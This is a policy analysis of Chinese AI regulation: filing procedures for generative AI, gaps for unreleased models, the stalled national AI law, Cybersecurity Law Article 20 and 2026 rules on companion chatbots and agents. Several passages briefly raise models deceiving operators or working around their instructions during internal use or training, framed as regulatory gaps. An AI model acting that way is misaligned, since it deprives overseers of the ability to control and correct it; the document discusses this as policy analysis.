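The route depends on whose model the service uses. A company that offers its own model normally goes through national filing (备案). A company whose app only calls a filed model, for instance through an application programming interface (API), registers (登记) with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to the CAC's latest notice on the subject, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), both processes start at the local branch, but a national filing ends with the CAC itself.

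To file with the algorithm registry, a company describes how it trained and deployed the algorithm, including the datasets it used, and submits a report assessing the algorithm's security. The authorities later publish a shortened version of the entry. Because the registry is organised by algorithm, some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

Lawyers cited by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang found the security assessment for generative AI services considerably more demanding, in both detail and time, than the older assessments for online services. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out what providers should check. After a preliminary draft, the committee added an assessment of the supply chain for the hardware and software underneath the model.

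Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page. It must also update the filing if the service changes and cancel it if the service closes.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications or functions. The CAC added 133 filings in September and October, including three for services that run on mobile phones and one for a service that simulates human interaction. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), a summary of CAC figures, gives 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025, so the CAC completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, up from 446 in all of 2025.

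These numbers do not show how many models or AI companies China has, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also leave out most entries in the older algorithm registry. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, gives an August 2024 count of 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms and 446 algorithms for information services, compared with only 188 generative AI services.

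### Whether filing works as a licence

The legal texts mostly treat filing as a notification. Article 17 of the Measures requires providers to follow the recommendation rule, which gives a company ten working days after launch to file its algorithm. If the documents are complete, the authorities have thirty working days to record the filing and issue a number. The April draft required the assessment and filing before launch, but the final Article 17 sets no time for either. Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain any permits mandated by statutes or administrative regulations, which suggests that the drafters did not regard filing as a permit.

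Angela Zhang disagrees. In *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she treats the security assessment as a licence to launch and writes that China was the only country to require one for such services. Companies' experience supports her. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a 2026 legal overview, tells providers to finish the procedures before launch, and a CAC enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 targeted services that had failed to file.

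The time filing takes also suggests that officials do more than record complete documents. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing to two months and now guided companies one by one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Recording documents would not take two months or require individual guidance. The officials were presenting the change as a favour to business, so they had no reason to exaggerate how long filing took.

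Apple's case shows how the filing requirement can delay a product. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, was among seven services on phones that completed filing in July 2026. Tim Cook, Apple's chairman, said in October that the features could now gradually come to China. The News' *Tim Cook announces major Apple Intelligence update for China* describes this as approval after years of regulatory delay. The iPhone filing did not cover tablets and laptops, and Shanghai's internet regulator announced their registration only in November, as bdnews24 reported in *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

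In September, the industry ministry updated the network access permit for an Apple phone to include the filing numbers of the AI models on it, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence, Alibaba Qwen set for late-October beta model launch*.

However, Apple is an unusual applicant. Foreign companies need a Chinese partner or a locally compliant model, and US-China relations may have delayed the approval more than any review of the software did. Beijing's figures are better evidence about ordinary Chinese companies.

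For a public chatbot built on a company's own model, filing seems to work as a licence, since the service cannot open to the public until officials have examined and accepted the application. It seems less like a licence for apps that call a filed model, since they only register locally. It is unclear how often the CAC refuses applications because its notices list only successful ones, but the total of more than a thousand suggests that most persistent applicants succeed.

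Calling the procedure a "filing" has legal consequences, because the CAC could not have created a licence by rule alone. The label avoids that problem as long as nobody challenges it, and a company that depends on the CAC's goodwill for its next model has good reasons not to object.

### What Article 2 leaves out

The Measures apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They cover a service even if the company offers it only through an API. Where the state has separate provisions for generative AI in news, film or the arts, those apply instead.

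Article 2 exempts companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, cultural bodies and similar organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without providing such services to the mainland public. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm that compared the two versions, read this as excluding both research and internal applications. A bank that uses a language model to summarise its own files is exempt, as is a laboratory that trains a model but never releases it.

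The wording is unclear about a company that runs a public chatbot while training a much stronger model it has not released. Read literally, the exemption protects only organisations that have not provided services to the public, so a strict regulator could claim that the measures cover everything the company does. The more natural interpretation is that they cover only the technology used in the public service, because the article begins with the use of generative AI to provide such a service. Under that interpretation the unreleased model is exempt, and a regulator would have only a weak argument for inspecting it.

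Even the strict interpretation would achieve little. The Measures regulate what data a provider may train on, what its service may generate, and how it must treat users and handle their complaints. Article 19 requires providers to explain their models, training data and algorithms to inspectors, which is probably the most useful power for anyone worried about frontier AI. But nothing in the Measures requires a developer to test whether a model can deceive its operators or break into computer systems, to limit what the model may do inside the company, or to keep a way of shutting it down.

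These gaps are serious for loss-of-control risk. A company may use its strongest model for months before selling it, for example to write code or to help design the next model. If that model acted against its operators' instructions, the accident would happen inside the company, before anyone had a duty to file. The security assessment comes at public release, and its original purpose was to protect the public from bad content. In April 2023 the CAC proposed a wider scope that covered research and development, but dropped it within three months.

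Models released outside the company without serving the Chinese public are in a similar position. A developer that sells its model only abroad provides nothing to the mainland public. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download may not be providing a "service".

Other ministries have begun to regulate AI through export controls. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. A week later, a state media account reported that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The ministries want to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, so these controls also don't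 cover a model that stays inside the laboratory.

### Mild on industry, strict on content

Zhang argues more broadly that the Measures encourage AI companies more than they restrain them. Foreign commentators had mostly read them as a burden on Chinese developers. She thinks they give the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to investors, officials and companies that the state wants the industry to grow. The Chinese government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict with them. US export controls on chips and a weak economy made it even less willing to be strict. She warns that this leniency could let regulation fall behind the technology until an accident happens.

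The changes between the draft and the final text are good evidence for her view, as is Beijing's personal guidance for applicants. Her article also records harsher actions. In early 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and Apple later removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. But these actions were mostly meant to keep foreign or unapproved chatbots away from Chinese users, and they put little pressure on a domestic company willing to file.

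She was also writing during a lenient period. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy into periods of looser and tighter control, and places 2022 to early 2025 in a "Catch-Up Era" when the government relaxed restrictions to revive the economy. By that account, the leniency she observed was part of a cycle and could end once leaders feel confident about the industry or frightened by it.

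Enforcement has become much more active since then. The law firm Merits & Tree reported in the October 2025 issue of its *人工智能月刊* that Beijing had punished its first case of false advertising made with AI. In February 2026 the CAC acted against false information that carried no AI label, and the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition involving AI, according to Merits & Tree. The campaign the CAC launched in April also covered poor security review, problems with training data, missing labels and false or harmful content. In June the agency opened a platform where the public can report violations.

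By July, the campaign's first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to the CAC's own figures, reported by Merits & Tree. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to removal from app stores. The filing and registration lists together had only 1,843 entries at the end of August, so unless the CAC counted many products for each entry, most of those 14,000 had never been on either list.

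Given this count, it is hard to argue that the Measures are mild for everyone. A small developer who puts an unfiled chatbot or face-swapping app online now runs a real risk of losing it, and the people whom such apps deceive get some of the protection that Zhang found missing. The large laboratories have a much easier time because they have the staff to complete a filing, local officials who want them to succeed, and no duty to file what they do not release. Zhang's description still holds for them, and her warning about accidents applies to them most because they train the most capable models.

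## The planned AI law and the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

A statute could close most of the gaps in the 2023 Measures. It could require a licence before a company trains a very large model, set fines high enough to matter to a large company, and impose duties on developers who have not released anything. The State Council has been planning a general AI law since 2023, but no official draft seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, but it requires far less of companies than a general law might.

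### From a named bill to a general promise

Each year the State Council publishes a plan of the bills and regulations its ministries are to write. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of expert comments, recounts that the State Council quietly announced it would work towards an AI law a few months after ChatGPT came out. The 2023 and 2024 plans both listed a draft AI law among the bills in preparation for the NPC Standing Committee. In 2025 the State Council left the bill out and wrote instead that it would "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law recent developments* (2025), a newsletter article.

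The Standing Committee's own plans were no firmer. Its five-year plan of September 2023 lists the healthy development of AI as a field in which it may take up bills when the time is right, but doesn't name a bill. In its 2025 plan, it asked the relevant departments to research and draft AI bills promptly but set no date for debating them.

| Date | Document | Position of the AI law |
|---|---|---|
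| 2023 | State Council's yearly plan | Draft AI law among the bills in preparation |
| September 2023 | Standing Committee's five-year plan | AI named as a field for possible bills, without a title |
| 2024 | State Council's yearly plan | Draft AI law again among the bills in preparation |
| 2025 | Yearly plans of both bodies | State Council drops the bill; both promise AI legislation in general terms |
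| 9 March 2026 | Standing Committee's report to the NPC | More research on AI legislation |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council's yearly plan | Preface promises faster "comprehensive legislation"; no AI bill in the lists |

Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued in the newspaper *Legal Daily* in May 2025 that the change did not make AI legislation less important. Plans often change, she wrote. The Stamp Tax Law and the revision of the Company Law were missing from some yearly plans but still passed, and the laws on family education and noise pollution passed under different titles from the ones first planned. She took the new wording to mean that the government wanted several laws, on data, algorithms and particular sectors, alongside a general one. Her examples show that a bill can return after leaving the list, but because they are all laws that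 passed, they don't show how many bills never returned.

The wording changed again in 2026. On 9 March, Standing Committee chair Zhao Leji told the NPC which laws the committee intended to write or revise that year, naming more than thirty (Zhao, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026)). He mentioned AI afterwards, in a separate sentence about strengthening "legislative research". Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong promised faster research on AI legislation, but she promised regulations on managing airspace by the end of the year (Xinhua, *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)).

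The State Council went further on 11 May, saying in the preface to its plan for the year that it would accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. It also promised better laws on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, and rules for the most important uses of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarised the plan accurately, but a reader could easily take the headline to mean that a bill was coming.

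The lists after the preface contain no AI bill. The plan, translated in full in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 bills for submission to the Standing Committee, each with the ministries drafting it, and another 28 in preparation, including an aerospace law and a cybercrime law. None of the 24 State Council regulations with named drafters has AI in its title either.

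The Standing Committee published its own plan the same day, and it does not exactly match the State Council's. For example, only the committee's plan included the revision of the Trademark Law. Xinhua's summary of the committee's plan, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), mentions no AI bill.

Official statements later in the year were hard to interpret, partly because of translation. In May Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng told a press conference that China would "accelerate legislation" on AI, in Global Times's (2026) English translation. The Chinese phrase in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* means something closer to speeding up research on such legislation and moving it forward. On 31 July a spokesman for the planning commission, the NDRC, spoke about AI policy. The headline of IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) says the commission will speed up the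 "AI Law", but the article reports only that he promised to monitor risks, issue warnings and prepare for emergencies.

On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said the commission was speeding up legislation to supervise AI through a model's whole life cycle, from development to operation (Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*). This is the most interesting statement for anyone worried about loss of control, because a law with that scope would cover models before release. But he gave no title for the law, and the fields he mentioned (data, computing power, algorithms and key uses) repeat those in the preface of the May plan.

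### What a place in the plan is worth

A bill with a named drafter usually advances through the legislature. The Ministry of Public Security was drafting the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, and the Standing Committee gave it a first reading in August. On 16 October, a State Council meeting chaired by the premier approved revisions of the Teachers Law and the Price Law in principle and decided to send them to the Standing Committee. Both were among the fourteen bills. At the same meeting, ministers heard a report on "AI Plus", the programme for spreading AI through the economy. They called for measures that differ by industry and level of risk, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026), but sent no AI bill to the legislature.

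The Standing Committee also kept its promises about specific laws. In March, Zhao had named the Water Law revision and the three new laws that the committee adopted on 6 November.

A bill in preparation has a title, so some ministry is presumably working on it, but the State Council has not committed to submitting it that year. The AI law was in preparation in 2023 and 2024 and did not advance.

A promise of research commits the government to even less. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* gives the example of a proposed law on the low-altitude economy, meaning drones and other aircraft that fly below 1,000 metres. The regulators agreed with the idea in principle but said the industry was still at an early stage and there was no mature foreign experience to learn from. The NPC committee then recommended that they "strengthen research" and propose legislation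 at a suitable time, a recommendation Wei calls formulaic. Delegates had also proposed an AI law again, but in February 2026 Wei found no meaningful news of it in the committees' reports.

The May promise to accelerate comprehensive legislation is stronger than a promise of research but weaker than a place on either list. It also leaves open whether the result would be one statute called the AI Law or several related laws.

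The State Council's two lists do not include every bill being drafted, however. On 29 July the CAC published a draft law against cyberbullying, including abuse that uses AI (AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026)). That bill is on neither list, so officials may also be drafting an AI law without having announced it. Even if they are, a bill that reached the Standing Committee at the start of 2027 would probably pass in the second half of that year or in early 2028, at the usual pace of three readings.

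### What scholars have drafted

The most detailed texts come from academics. A group of scholars led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, which was the subject of DigiChina's forum. Another group published a full draft in March 2024, available in English as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). These texts have no official status, and the scholars cannot submit a bill. But the texts show what a general law could do that CAC rules cannot.

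The 2024 draft covers the development, provision and use of AI, and also activities abroad that may affect China's national security. Developers and providers would have to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision and audits. These duties would apply to a laboratory with an unreleased model, which the 2023 Measures most likely exempt. But they appear in a chapter of general principles, and without more detailed rules a company could meet them with very little effort.

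Other articles need a basis in higher law. One lets a government department take over computing infrastructure, or appoint another operator to do so, if serious risks arise or the operator can no longer run it. The CAC could not order this under a rule of its own, because a takeover interferes with a company's property. Another article requires providers to tell users about a product's "licensing or public filing information". This suggests that the drafters expected some AI products to need a licence, a requirement that a departmental rule cannot create.

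The scholars were at least as interested in helping the industry, and a company might well prefer this law to the current rules. Eighteen articles on promoting AI come before the chapter on users' rights. They provide for shared computing power, public data, tax credits and preference in government purchasing. One would let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment, as long as the use differs from the work's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner.

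### Why there is no bill yet

The State Council does not appear to have explained why it dropped the bill in 2025. Commentators have suggested several reasons, some much better supported than others.

One possible reason is that the technology changes too fast. Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, said in May 2026 that the wider effects of many new things become visible only after ten years or so (Southern People Weekly's *Yao Xu* (2026)). He wants lawmakers to move "fast in small steps". This is advice about how to make law and doesn't show what officials were thinking. There is better evidence from the low-altitude economy, where regulators told the legislature that a general law would come too early. He Rong and Wu Zeng both mentioned AI and the low-altitude economy together in 2026, so the ministries may well think the same about AI.

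But fast change is mostly a reason to keep the law short. A statute can set out who is responsible, what penalties apply and which activities need a licence, and leave the technical details to rules that a ministry can change in a few months.

The government may also fear that a law would slow the industry down. The Geopolitechs article says it would be a genuine surprise if China adopted anything like the European Union's AI Act, given the country's situation at home and abroad. It predicts something between a full AI law and the present mixture of rules. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticises people who call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. It argues that they treat AI as a single thing and let anxiety about risk drive the law.

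Officials give growth a high priority, which helps explain why a strict AI law is unlikely but does not by itself explain why there is no law. The usual name for the planned legislation refers to AI's "healthy development", and the NDRC's spokesman compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. But an AI law can favour industry, as the scholars' draft shows, and Chinese developers would gain from clear rules on training data.

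Disagreement among ministries is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Creemers and Sheehan both describe Chinese regulators as rivals, and a general AI law would have to give one department the main responsibility. The Ministry of Justice and the NDRC both spoke publicly about AI legislation in 2026, while the State Council's plan named nobody to draft it. This could reflect a dispute or early cooperation between ministries. Wei's newsletter reports a clearer dispute over an agricultural insurance law. Two ministries and the office of a Party group on rural affairs called that law very necessary, and the financial regulator replied that the time was not yet ripe. No similar exchange about an AI law has become public.

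The last reason is that existing rules may be good enough for now. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, describes the system of AI regulation as basically complete. In the same month, Zhang Linghan (2026) wrote in *Progressive AI regulation* that China stands out for fast, targeted responses to concrete problems rather than for a single overarching law. Two officials have expressed similar views. Wu Zeng praised "small-incision" lawmaking, or narrow legislation on a specific problem. Wang Hongyu, a division chief on the Standing Committee's expert staff, the Legislative Affairs Commission, favours a tailored approach, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

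The courts have also made a general law less urgent. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, reproduced in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026). Judges are to decide these cases under existing law, including the Civil Code and the laws on copyright, product quality and personal information. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a company is liable only if it was at fault. To determine fault, judges consider how autonomous the system was, what risks it carried, and what the developer did or could have done to prevent harm.

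Officials' statements support this explanation more than any other. It also fits the government's practice since 2021 of issuing one narrow rule after another. But it can't be complete, because the State Council would hardly promise to accelerate comprehensive legislation if it thought the existing rules were enough. Most likely officials want a general law eventually but see little harm in waiting while the CAC can deal with new problems by issuing rules.

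### The case for a general law

Most Chinese scholars who defend the gradual approach also want a general law eventually. *Legal Daily* interviewed two of them in 2026, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) presents excerpts of what they said as one continuous text, so readers cannot tell which scholar made which point.

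They defend the present order of work, arguing that AI carries very different risks in different industries and that a law covering all of them tends to be too general. Court cases, local legislation and pilot programmes can show what works before the legislature writes it into national law. For now, they want lawmakers to remove barriers to AI development and fill gaps on data, intellectual property and liability.

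They also want the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments moved into higher-level legislation when appropriate, to give the rules more authority and make them easier to enforce. This is among their priorities for the next three to five years. The excerpts call the existing rules "administrative regulations", but the CAC's filing rules are departmental rules. These rank lower, which strengthens the case for legislation. A filing requirement that works like a licence would have a much firmer legal basis if a statute created it. Lawmakers could then set a fine high enough to matter to a large laboratory, and would have to state openly when officials may refuse an application.

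A general law could also bring together duties that are now scattered. Quan Heng, Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, proposed such a law with several other NPC delegates in 2025. According to Geopolitechs' summary of a *Legal Daily* report, the delegates argued that the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law each regulate only one element of AI, and that local regulations rank too low to govern systems used across provinces. They wanted the law to sort AI into prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and low-risk systems. These categories closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, which Geopolitechs considers the model Beijing is least likely to follow.

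Local governments have been testing parts of such a law. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, before large language models were widely known, mainly to build up the industry. The drafts of 2026 put more weight on safety, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine *Liaowang*. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had given their drafts a first reading by October, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third. Jiangsu's draft would require AI providers to explain decisions that affect people in fields such as health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou's would provide for action against employers who use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. Drafts in Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new technologies whose risks are still uncertain.

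People interviewed for that article, including local lawmakers, still wanted a national law for the largest questions, such as who is responsible for AI, citizens' rights, and governance across regions. They wanted it to state that AI has no legal personality and that humans bear the responsibility, and to divide liability among providers, deployers and users. The Supreme People's Court had already answered part of this in its September guidance. But a court acts only after someone has suffered harm and brought a case, and it cannot require a laboratory to test a model in advance.

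The magazine also mentions recent reports of AI agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training, and says these reports make it more urgent to keep AI explainable and predictable. None of the local provisions it describes directly addresses that problem. Jiangsu's duty to explain decisions protects patients and bank customers, but would do little to reveal that a model in training was working around its operators' instructions.

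Someone worried mainly about loss of control therefore has a good reason to want national legislation, but it need not be a general AI law. Where no statute exists, the State Council can create a licence by administrative regulation, and its regulations can set higher fines than the CAC's rules can. The plan for 2026 already has the CAC and the industry and public security ministries revising the State Council's measures on internet information services. Adding AI filing to those measures would meet part of Zhi and Dai's request without a vote in the legislature. But the measures would still regulate services, so the drafters would have to widen them considerably to cover models that nobody outside the company uses.

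### How AI got into the Cybersecurity Law

The revision of the Cybersecurity Law started with the CAC and originally had little to do with AI. The agency published proposed amendments for comment in September 2022 and a new version in March 2025, both dealing mainly with penalties. The Standing Committee gave the bill its first reading in September 2025 and passed it at the second, about seven weeks later, on 28 October.

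The AI article seems to have entered the bill between the two readings. On 23 October Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced that the new draft would include provisions on AI research, infrastructure, ethics and safety supervision. According to An's *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*, Wang explained that AI and other new technologies had created new challenges and that cybercrime was taking new forms. The Standing Committee adopted the text five days later. So although the CAC was responsible for much of the amendment, the AI article was probably developed in the legislature.

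The text of the new Article 20 shows why nobody held it up. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, the first paragraph commits "the state" to supporting basic research on AI and the development of key technologies such as algorithms. The state must also build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision", and promote the use of AI. The second paragraph encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, separate from the chapters that set out companies' security duties.

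Article 20 therefore creates no duties that a developer could break, and it carries no fine of its own. It does not name the department responsible for monitoring or define what counts as a risk. Developers do have duties under other parts of the law, such as securing their networks and preparing for security incidents, and the amendment raised some of the fines for neglecting them. But these duties apply to almost any company that runs a computer network. Lawmakers wrote them to keep attackers out, without considering models that act against their own operators.

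When lawmakers want to regulate a technology, they can write a much more specific law than Article 20, as the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law shows. Article 20 sets no test, names no responsible party and gives no instruction to any ministry. Under the draft revision, a self-driving car may use public roads only after it has passed a test of whether it follows traffic rules and its owner has registered it. The manufacturer or importer is responsible for the car's traffic offences. Manufacturers must keep the car safe on the road and protect its network and data, and may not exaggerate what it can do. The draft also requires the Ministry of Public Security to take the lead in writing detailed measures on offences, according to *People's Daily*'s *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026).

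### What Article 20 gives the CAC

The new article matters more to the regulator than to companies. For the first time, a statute lists supervising AI's risks among the state's tasks, and the CAC can cite it when writing rules. The article also supports rules that were already in place. Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law whose *Guangming Daily* article Cowhig translated, writes that the amendment confirms in statute the experience gained from earlier rules, such as those on deep synthesis and generative AI.

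It is debatable whether Article 20 is a sufficient basis for a departmental rule that adds to companies' duties. The CAC could argue that Article 20 directs the state to strengthen the supervision of AI, that the same law puts the CAC in charge of coordinating cybersecurity, and that a duty to test models carries out both provisions. A critic could answer that Article 20 states a policy without granting a power. When the legislature wants a department to make rules, it usually names the department and the subject, as in the draft on self-driving cars. Article 20 is the kind of vague clause that Wang Kewen criticises.

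The CAC's interpretation would probably hold in practice because the State Council, which could annul such a rule, has promised better governance of AI.

Article 20 could most help the CAC regulate models that companies have not released because, unlike the 2023 Measures, it is not limited to services for the public. The CAC could plausibly rely on it for a rule requiring developers to assess dangerous capabilities during training and report what they find, but not for a rule requiring a licence for training. If the reporting duty rested only on Article 20, the CAC could normally penalise violations only with the small fines that a departmental rule can create.

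## The 2026 rules on human-like AI and AI agents

The CAC issued two AI documents in the spring of 2026. The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法), published on 10 April, cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. The Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见), published on 8 May, cover AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software with little supervision. Only the Interim Measures bind companies, even though agents act with more autonomy than companion chatbots.

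| | April Measures | May Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Departmental rule, Order No. 21 | Normative document |
| Issuing bodies | CAC, planning commission (NDRC), industry ministry, public security ministry, market regulator | CAC, NDRC, industry ministry |
| Stated basis | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law, State Council regulation on protecting minors online | State Council's "AI Plus" opinions |
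| Start date | 15 July 2026 | None given |
| Penalties of its own | Warnings, orders to stop the service, fines of up to 200,000 yuan | None |

The May document's form suggests that it is almost certainly a policy paper rather than a departmental rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) says the three bodies "jointly issued" it (联合印发), a phrase used for circulating policy papers, whereas a departmental rule comes with a signed order. Departments also don't title their rules "Opinions". According to the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the document is meant to carry out the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions (2025). The English report on the government's website, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026),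 calls it "implementation guidelines".

### Who signs a joint rule and who enforces it

The CAC leads these joint rules and the ministries consent to them. According to the published order for the deep synthesis rule, the CAC's leadership meeting adopted the text and the two co-signing ministries consented. The order for the recommendation rule has the same form, and the April Measures probably went through the same steps. They also followed the pattern of the generative AI measures. The CAC published the draft in its own name on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*, and the other four bodies joined for the final version.

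Article 4 of the Measures puts the CAC in charge of planning and coordination, and the other departments supervise within their own responsibilities, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. The Measures do not specify which ministry handles which duty, so each body's contribution is mostly a guess from its ordinary work. The NDRC can fit companion apps into its economic planning, and the industry ministry regulates telecommunications and technology companies. The police deal with fraud and threats to users' lives, and the market regulator pursues false advertising and unfair competition. Article 4 also gives a role to the press and publication authority, which did not sign the Measures.

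The enforcement rules are a little more specific. If a service poses a fairly large safety risk or has an accident, the CAC, the NDRC, the industry ministry or the police can summon the company's legal representative or main manager and demand changes. The same four can impose penalties under statutes and State Council regulations. For penalties the Measures themselves create, Article 30 names only the CAC, the industry ministry and the police. Both lists are open-ended, so the NDRC's absence from the second may mean nothing, though the NDRC is a planning commission and has no obvious reason to fine chatbot companies.

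The May Opinions are mainly a plan for developing an industry, and the police and the market regulator did not sign them. Only ten of the 38 numbered points come under the heading on security, while nineteen describe uses the government wants to promote, from factory scheduling to preparing court documents.

### Duties, thresholds and fines for companion services

The April Measures apply to services that offer the public in mainland China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of speaking. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, teaching and research are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The December draft, as quoted in Han Kun's January comment, covered emotional interaction in general, so adding the word "continuing" narrowed the rule.

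The definition is still loose. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the definition and the lack of clarity about who is being regulated. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This would help where one company runs a companion app on another's model, because the Measures give "the provider" duties on training data that only the model's developer may be able to carry out.

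Many of the duties concern users' relationships with the AI. A company may not aim for its service to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or addict them. The service also may not flatter users until they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It must tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time whenever they have used it for two hours without a break. Article 18 applies this reminder to all users, although a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), ties it to signs of addiction.

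If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion. Dong and Wang object that the Measures identify vulnerable users by age alone, and would also consider users' mental state. The company must let users copy and delete their chats. It may not train models on sensitive personal information from those chats without separate consent, unless a statute or administrative regulation allows it.

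A company must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of these cases:

- it launches the service or adds companion features to an existing one;
- new technology changes the service substantially;
- the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service may endanger national security or the public interest.

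Launching a service is enough to trigger the assessment requirement, so even a very small service needs one. The company does the assessment itself, and the provincial office reviews the reports on paper once a year. If a company has not done a proper assessment, the office orders a new one and can inspect the premises. App stores must check every companion app's assessment and filing and act against apps that break the rules, for instance by refusing to list them. This arrangement can keep a service off the market without any official refusing permission, even though a departmental rule cannot create a licence.

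The CAC left fines out of the final generative AI measures but included them in these rules, at the maximums the State Council allows for departmental rules. If a company refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one, the authorities can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm.

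### What companies did before the rules took effect

On 4 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen told users that they would remove the features for building and chatting with custom characters, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. It planned to switch the feature off on 15 July and let users see their old data until 15 October. Qwen planned to remove human-like and user-created characters on 10 July and related functions on 15 July. Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories, as China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports.

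These characters were role-playing chatbots that people used for company, language practice or writing scenes. They had little in common with the task-performing agents in the May Opinions. But the companies called them "agents", so the headline of Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, described the companies as disabling AI agents.

The Measures do not ban virtual partners for adults, so the companies went further than they had to. Doubao explained the change only as a product adjustment, and its notice sent users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. ByteDance seems to have moved the business rather than closed it. It may have wanted to keep age checks, emergency contacts and two-hour reminders out of an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary work, but that reason is a guess. The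 reports mostly describe what the companies announced in early July, not what they did afterwards. Companion services did survive, though, since one service that completed national filing in September or October simulates human interaction.

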